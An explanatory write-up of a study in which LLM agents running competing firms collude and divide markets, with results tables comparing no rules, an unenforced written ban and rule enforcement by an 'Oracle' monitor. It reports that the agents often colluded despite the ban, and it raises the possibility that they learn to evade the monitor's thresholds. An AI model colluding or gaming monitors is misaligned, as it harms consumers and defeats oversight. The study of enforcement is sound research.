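Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared this institution with two other conditions. In one, the firms had no rules about collusion. In the other, their prompts contained a ban on collusion and market division, but nobody enforced it. Each condition had 90 runs, divided equally among six combinations of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They scored collusion from 0 to 4 according to how far specialisation and market concentration exceeded their levels in a competitive equilibrium.

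| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| average level of collusion | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

Enforcement reduced average collusion in all six model combinations. The written ban had mixed effects: collusion fell from 3.20 to 2.40 when both firms used Grok-4 Fast, but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 when both used GPT-5 Mini. The institution took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, so the possibility of sanctions was not enough on its own to make the firms comply.

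Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues give a condition for effective deterrence:

```
p × S ≥ extra profit per round from collusion
```

Here *p* is the probability that the evidence triggers sanctions, and *S* is the expected loss when it does. If collusion adds $100 and triggers sanctions half the time, *S* must be at least $200 to offset the gain. But this assumes that compliant firms are never sanctioned. If they face the same loss 10% of the time, complying reduces the risk by only 40 percentage points, so *S* must be at least $250. Wrongly attributing violations is therefore unfair and also weakens deterrence.

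The experiment provides good evidence that enforcement reduced market division in this simulation. The evidence that the Oracle identified the right norm is weaker. Specialisation is direct evidence of market division, but firms might specialise without coordinating, by reacting to past prices and profits. The market data therefore cannot establish that a firm violated "P2_independent_decision". A separate rule against lasting market division would match the evidence better.

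The Oracle also monitors concentration and specialisation, the same quantities that determine the collusion score. The firms could have learned to stay below its thresholds while keeping prices high in some other way, a risk that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge. Total profits fell from about $79,800 to $66,800 per run, but the fines may account for some of the drop.

The experiment also does not show whether identifiers help offenders correct their behaviour. The log contains the rule's identifier, but the printed examples of notices to firms do not. These notices list all the monitored categories, give the firm's status and any penalties, and advise it to diversify. This advice works because the main offence has one obvious correction. A seller who might have broken either N1 or N2 would need the identifier as well. To measure the identifier's value, an experiment would have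 to keep the sanctions the same and vary only whether the notice named the broken rule.
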